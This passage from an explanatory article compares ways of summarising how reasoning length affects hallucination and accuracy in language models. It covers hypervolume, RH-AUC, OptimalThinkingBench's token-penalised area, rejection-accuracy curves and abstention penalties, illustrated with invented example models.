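The Anytime Index differs from a plain average in a way that matters for hallucination. Before computing the area, Zhang and colleagues replace each score with the best score at that length or any shorter one. On a set of competition mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120B averaged 43.9% across the budgets and had fallen to 32.0% by the largest, yet its index was 54.4%. (The index also divides by the best score of any method, but that was 100% on this test.)

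Using the best score so far makes sense for someone who can keep the answer from an earlier, better length. But it would turn Model 1's perception scores of 70, 60 and 50 into 70, 70 and 70, hiding the decline, so the plain average is better for studying hallucination.

### Hypervolume

*Hypervolume* comes from multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with conflicting goals. One pair of scores *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines the hypervolume of a set of points as the size of the region that the set dominates, bounded by a fixed reference point. This definition assumes that lower numbers are better, so we reverse it for accuracy scores, where higher is better.

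With (0, 0) as the reference point, each pair of scores is the top right corner of a rectangle whose bottom left corner is at zero. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together, counting any overlap once. For Model 2, with the scores as fractions, that is

0.40 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.68 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.280 + 0.068 + 0.050 = 0.398

Unlike RH-AUC, the hypervolume has a direct interpretation. It is the probability that at least one of the model's settings meets both a user's minimum reasoning score and their minimum perception score, if each minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

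Hypervolume avoids several of RH-AUC's faults. When Model 2's perception at short length improves from 70 to 90, its RH-AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.475, but its hypervolume rises from 0.398 to 0.478. More generally, Guerreiro and colleagues note that a set of points that dominates another always has a larger hypervolume, and that only measures based on hypervolume have this property.

Settings that nobody should choose also have little or no effect on hypervolume. A dominated pair adds nothing, because its rectangle lies inside another one. In the earlier example of a model that scores (40, 70), (60, 65) and (61, 40), perception drops sharply at the third setting. Including that setting raises the model's RH-AUC from 0.50 to 0.89, but its hypervolume only from 0.410 to 0.414.

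One drawback is that testing more lengths can raise the hypervolume but never lower it, so researchers should compare models at the same number of lengths. If a researcher tested Model 1 at five lengths instead of three and the new pairs, (45, 65) and (55, 55), lay on the same straight line as the original three, its hypervolume would rise from 0.390 to 0.395.

The choice of reference point is a bigger problem. Hypervolume can be highly sensitive to it, according to *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026). One common rule takes the pairs that no other pair dominates and, on each axis, sets the reference point below their lowest value by a tenth of their range.

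Applying this rule to all the invented models except Model 4 reverses part of the ranking. The undominated pairs are (40, 70) and (60, 68), so the reference point is (38, 67.8). Model 6 had the largest hypervolume of the five when the reference was (0, 0). Now Model 2 is first, and Model 6 ties with Models 1 and 3. The rule has made a 2-point range in perception count as much as a 20-point range in reasoning. (Adding Model 4 breaks the rule completely. Its best pair, (60, 70), dominates every other pair, so it becomes the reference point and every hypervolume is zero.)

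*R2 v2* (2024) explains that a distant reference point favours the ends of the curve, while a close one excludes any points beyond it. With (0, 0) as the reference, raising Model 2's reasoning score by one point at its long setting adds 0.005 to its hypervolume, but raising its perception score by one point at its medium setting adds only 0.001. Still, (0, 0) is a sensible default for accuracy scores because it doesn't depend on which models are compared.

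### How the summaries rank the six models

The table uses lengths of 100, 200 and 300 tokens, with (0, 0) as the reference point. RH-AUC is rescaled within each model, and ranks are in brackets.

| | Reasoning, average over length | Perception, average over length | Average of the two | Hypervolume | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 60 | 55 (joint 3rd) | 0.390 (4th) | 0.50 (joint 3rd) |
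| Model 2 | 50 | 64 | 57 (2nd) | 0.398 (3rd) | 0.70 (joint 1st) |
| Model 3 | 50 | 56 | 53 (5th) | 0.382 (5th) | 0.30 (5th) |
| Model 4 | 50 | 60 | 55 (joint 3rd) | 0.420 (1st) | 0.50 (joint 3rd) |
| Model 5 | 20 | 24 | 22 (6th) | 0.068 (6th) | 0.70 (joint 1st) |
| Model 6 | 59 | 68 | 63.5 (1st) | 0.408 (2nd) | undefined |

All three summaries rank Model 2 above Model 1 and Model 1 above Model 3. These three models have the same scores at the shortest and longest lengths, so they differ only in how soon perception declines. The summaries differ most on Model 5, which is by far the worst model but ties for first place on RH-AUC.

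Models 4 and 6 rank differently depending on whether the user can choose the length. Hypervolume ranks Model 4 higher because its long setting is better than any of Model 6's settings, by 2 points of perception. But at 100 tokens, Model 6 is 18 points better in both abilities. Model 6 is therefore the better choice for someone who can't control the length, and the average over length ranks it higher.

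Area over length can't distinguish Model 1 from Model 4, even with reasoning and perception in separate columns, but hypervolume can because Model 4 reaches its best reasoning and its best perception at the same setting, while Model 1 reaches them at different settings.

### OptimalThinkingBench

None of these summaries counts token use against a model. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) wanted a score that penalises a model both for wasting tokens on easy questions and for reasoning too little on hard ones. Their benchmark, *OptimalThinkingBench* (published at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference), has a separate set of questions for each fault.

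The easy set has 1,460 questions. Of these, 133 are easy mathematics problems, and Llama-4-Maverick, a model from Meta, wrote the other 1,327 on 72 subjects. One of the model's questions is how long a 1-metre steel rod is in centimetres. The researchers kept a question written by the model only if it gave the matching answer in all eight further attempts. The hard set has 550 puzzles of 11 kinds and 60 competition mathematics problems.

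On the easy set, a correct answer counts only if the model used fewer than *t* reasoning tokens. The researchers compute the accuracy under this rule for every threshold *t* from 0 to *t*_max, which they set at 1,000. The average of these accuracies is the area under the curve.

The area turns out to be a simple charge for tokens. Take a correct answer that used *k* tokens. It counts at every threshold above *k* and at none below, so the share of thresholds at which it counts is (*t*_max − *k*) / *t*_max. The answer therefore earns

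max(0, 1 − *k* / *t*_max)

A wrong answer scores 0, and the area is the average score over all the questions. With *t*_max at 1,000, a correct answer loses a tenth of its full score for every 100 tokens used, until the score reaches 0 at 1,000 tokens. It stays at 0 after that, so a correct answer that took 20,000 tokens scores the same as one that took 1,000.

The choice of *t*_max determines how much each token lowers the score of a correct answer. A correct answer that used 800 tokens scores 0.2 if *t*_max is 1,000 but 0.6 if it is 2,000. Suppose one model answers every question correctly with 800 tokens, and another answers half of them correctly without reasoning. The second model scores higher when *t*_max is 1,000 (0.5 to 0.2), but the first scores higher when it is 2,000 (0.6 to 0.5). Aggarwal and colleagues use an area because any single threshold is hard to justify, but choosing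 *t*_max raises much of the same difficulty.

In *Correct, Concise and Complete*, Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues set *t*_max for each dataset to the average response length of the model they started with. This allows for harder questions needing more tokens, but an extra token then lowers the score more on some datasets than on others. The reported areas also can't come from the formula as printed. Under that formula, a correct answer scores at most 1, so the area can't exceed the accuracy, yet the paper reports an area of 71.6 for a model with an accuracy of 69.9%.

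The final score in *OptimalThinkingBench* is the harmonic mean of the area on easy questions and plain accuracy on hard ones. These are results from 2025, in percent except for the token counts:

| | Accuracy, easy | Average tokens, easy | Area, easy | Accuracy, hard | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 98.1 | 1,588 | 16.3 | 47.7 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 95.9 | 0 | 95.8 | 14.0 | 24.5 |
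| o3 | 97.5 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest final score of the 33 models. On the easy questions, it was slightly less accurate than Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, so its 62-point lead in area comes entirely from using fewer tokens.

Merged scores often hide opposing changes, as the two rows for Qwen3-8B show. Turning reasoning on makes the model far better at hard questions and far more wasteful on easy ones, yet the final score hardly moves. The low accuracy on hard questions with reasoning off is partly a result of how the tasks were selected. The researchers kept only tasks on which a small model with reasoning beat a much larger model without it by more than 10 points.

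Instructions to the model also affect the area under the curve. When Aggarwal and colleagues told a group of Qwen3 models not to overthink, their average area rose from 19.4 to 29.5, and they used 23% fewer tokens on easy questions with no loss of accuracy.

This area covers a range of token counts, but the researchers compute it from a single run in which the model answers each question at its natural length. They apply every threshold to that run, so they don't learn what the model would have answered with less reasoning, and the area isn't based on a trade-off curve. Accuracy under the threshold can't fall as *t* rises, so the curve can't show harm from longer reasoning.

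The area also doesn't measure hallucination, because a false answer, an abstention and a correct answer that took 1,000 tokens all score 0. It is useful for comparing what models cost to run on easy questions, but it can't replace a perception score or a hallucination rate.

Srivastava and colleagues also penalize token use in their harmonic mean, but they rescale each model's average length between the shortest and longest averages in the study, so adding one very wordy model would make the others look more efficient.

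### Varying how often the model abstains

The area under the rejection-accuracy curve summarizes accuracy as the model declines more questions, rather than as reasoning length changes. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) use it in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*. They collect about 40 responses to each question, group those with the same answer, and take the most common answer as final. The more the responses disagree, the lower that answer's confidence. The researchers then reject the least confident answers, measure accuracy on the rest, and average this accuracy over all possible cut-offs.

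Suppose a model answers four questions, and its answers from most to least confident are right, right, wrong and right. Its accuracy is 100% if it keeps only the first answer, 100% if it keeps two, 67% if it keeps three and 75% if it keeps all four, so the average is about 85%. If the wrong answer had been the least confident, the average would be about 94%, with the same number of right answers. The area is therefore higher when a model gets more answers right and when it is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

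This suits a system that can pass doubtful questions to a person. A researcher studying reasoning length could compute the area at each length to see whether longer reasoning makes the model's confidence a better predictor of its errors. But like RH-AUC, the area averages over many operating points. It covers every possible rejection rate, including one at which the model answers almost nothing, while a company will normally run its system at one rate.

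### Training for the average

Developers can also train a model to do well across a range of lengths. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cut each reasoning trace at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens during training and made the model answer at each cut. The reward was the average accuracy over the four budgets, weighted either equally or in proportion to length. With equal weights, this amounts to training on the area under the curve of accuracy against length.

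They trained a small model on mathematics problems and compared it with the same model trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that rewards only the final answer. Average accuracy over 32 budgets up to 8,000 tokens was 46.0%, compared with 43.0% for GRPO. Accuracy at the full 8,000 tokens was also higher, at 52.5% compared with 50.7%, so the gain at short lengths didn't reduce accuracy at long ones.

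Only about 1 point of this 3-point gain came from rewarding the shorter budgets. Qi and colleagues also trained a version that kept their other changes but rewarded only the full budget, and it averaged 44.9%.

This reward could make hallucination worse on questions of fact. A correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so a model never gains by abstaining. Subtracting points for wrong answers at each budget would remove the incentive to guess, though the paper didn't test this.

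### When the user chooses the length

If users can set the length, they need the scores at the best setting, and which setting is best depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Here are the net scores of an invented model on 100 questions, again with a loss of *p* points for each wrong answer:

| Effort | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | *p* = 0 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
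| Medium | 52 | 18 | 30 | 52 | 34 | −2 |
| High | 58 | 34 | 8 | 58 | 24 | −44 |

High effort is best if wrong answers carry no penalty, medium if each one cancels one right answer, and low if each one cancels three. At *p* = 20, every setting has a negative total, so nobody should use this model without checking its answers. A user can see all this from three short rows, but not from any single area.

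Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, applied this kind of scoring to two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, at budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens. With no penalty for errors, the two models' scores rose at about the same rate as each other over this range. When a wrong answer lost 1 point and the models could abstain if their confidence was low, DeepSeek-R1-32B was well ahead at the larger budgets. The test had only 30 problems, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but the comparison shows how scoring without a penalty can hide a difference between two models. Jurayj and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without the penalty.

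The setting that scores best among several usually does so partly by luck, so its score tends to be too high. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the setting on one set of questions and scoring it on another.

A user who mainly wants to save tokens may prefer a summary that gives a length instead of a score. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) defines the *minimum sufficient budget* as the smallest budget at which a model reaches 95% of its unlimited accuracy and stays there at every higher budget. On two sets of fairly routine mathematics problems, this was 256 tokens, the smallest budget tested. On harder competition problems, accuracy never stabilized, so no budget met this definition.

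When reasoning and perception trade off against each other, their minimum budgets differ. If we treat the long setting as unlimited, Model 1 needs that setting to reach 95% of its final reasoning score, but the short setting is enough for perception, which is best there. The two budgets show the conflict, but the user still has to decide which ability matters more.

Users can do better still if software sets the length for each question. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest accuracy that six open models could reach for a given average number of tokens. It considers three kinds of control: switching reasoning on or off for each question, setting a token limit for each question, and choosing a stopping point for each individual trace. Finer control always did at least as well as coarser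 control. These results are upper limits because the calculation uses the measured accuracy at every stopping point, which real software has to guess. The existing methods tested in the paper all fell short of these limits.

### When the length varies

Sometimes the user can't control the length. For example, a provider might cut reasoning short when its servers are busy. The right summary is then the average score across lengths, weighted by how often each length occurs.

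Suppose 70% of a company's requests get short reasoning, 20% medium and 10% long. Model 1's average perception score is

0.7 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 66%

When 30% of requests get long reasoning, Model 1 is the better choice. Both models average 44% in reasoning, but Model 1 averages higher than Model 4's 54% in perception. If 70% of requests got long reasoning instead, Model 4 would lead in perception by 66% to 54%. RH-AUC gives both models 0.50 in either case.

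This weighting assumes that length does not depend on the question. If a model reasons for longer on harder questions, scores from an average set of questions will be misleading at the shortest and longest lengths. The company should instead run the model at its normal setting on a sample of its own questions.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* also tested its six models under limits from 1,000 tokens upwards. How well a model performed under a small limit depended more on how few tokens it normally used than on how accurate it was without a limit. A ranking from unlimited runs may therefore be a poor guide for someone whose requests often get cut short.

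### When errors are dangerous

An average can hide a very bad result at one length. If a false statement could injure someone, the lowest score at any length that could occur in use is a safer summary. Of the six invented models, Model 6 has the highest such score for perception, at 68%. Models 1 to 4 all fall to 50% at some length, and Model 5 falls to 10%. Qi and colleagues note that performing well at every budget is a stricter requirement than performing well on average.

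The worst length isn't always the longest. Among the settings Zhao and colleagues tested for GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA, the hallucination rate was highest with no reasoning. It makes sense to leave out lengths that users can reliably prevent. For the model with the late collapse, perception falls to 40% at the long setting, but if a company can rule out that setting, the model's worst case is 65%.

The lowest of several measured scores tends to be too low, for the same reason that the highest tends to be too high, and the error grows with the number of lengths tested. For safety, this error is at least on the cautious side, but it makes comparisons unfair if one model is tested at three lengths and another at ten.

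### A minimum report

Most researchers don't know who will use their results, so they can't choose the right summary for every reader. They can publish enough for readers to work out their own:

1. The reasoning score and the perception score at each setting, plotted against the tokens the model used. Each score needs its own token count.
2. The shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each setting, for any test that allows abstention.
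3. The distribution of lengths. Verma recommends four items: the token limit, the actual lengths (preferably the median and some high percentiles), the share of responses that hit the limit, and the rules for stopping.
4. An interval for each score and for any summary, found by resampling the questions.
5. A separate measure of stability.

The gap between the highest and lowest perception scores is enough for the last item, if the report also gives the gap's direction and the token counts.

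Guan and colleagues offer a more detailed version. They cut each trace about every 256 tokens, had the model answer 16 times from each cut, and found the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. They then measured the share of tokens that came after that cut and the accuracy lost between it and the end of the trace. Across six models and four groups of questions, 64.3% of the tokens came after that cut, and accuracy was 9.03 points lower at the end.

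The share of tokens generated after the best point and the drop in accuracy from that point measure different things. On a set of mathematics problems, 78.8% of the tokens came after the best point but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points, so the extra reasoning was wasteful but mostly harmless. On hard science questions, a smaller share of the tokens came after the best point (61.4%), but accuracy fell by 16.98 points.

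The accuracy losses are probably overestimated, because picking the best of many cuts favours those that scored well by chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly at every point in its trace. With 16 answers at each of 32 cuts, the best cut would score about 75% on average, so accuracy would seem to fall by about 25 points even though it had not changed. The bias is much smaller on questions that a model almost always or almost never gets right. A researcher could remove it by using half of the answers to find the best cut and the other half to measure the loss.
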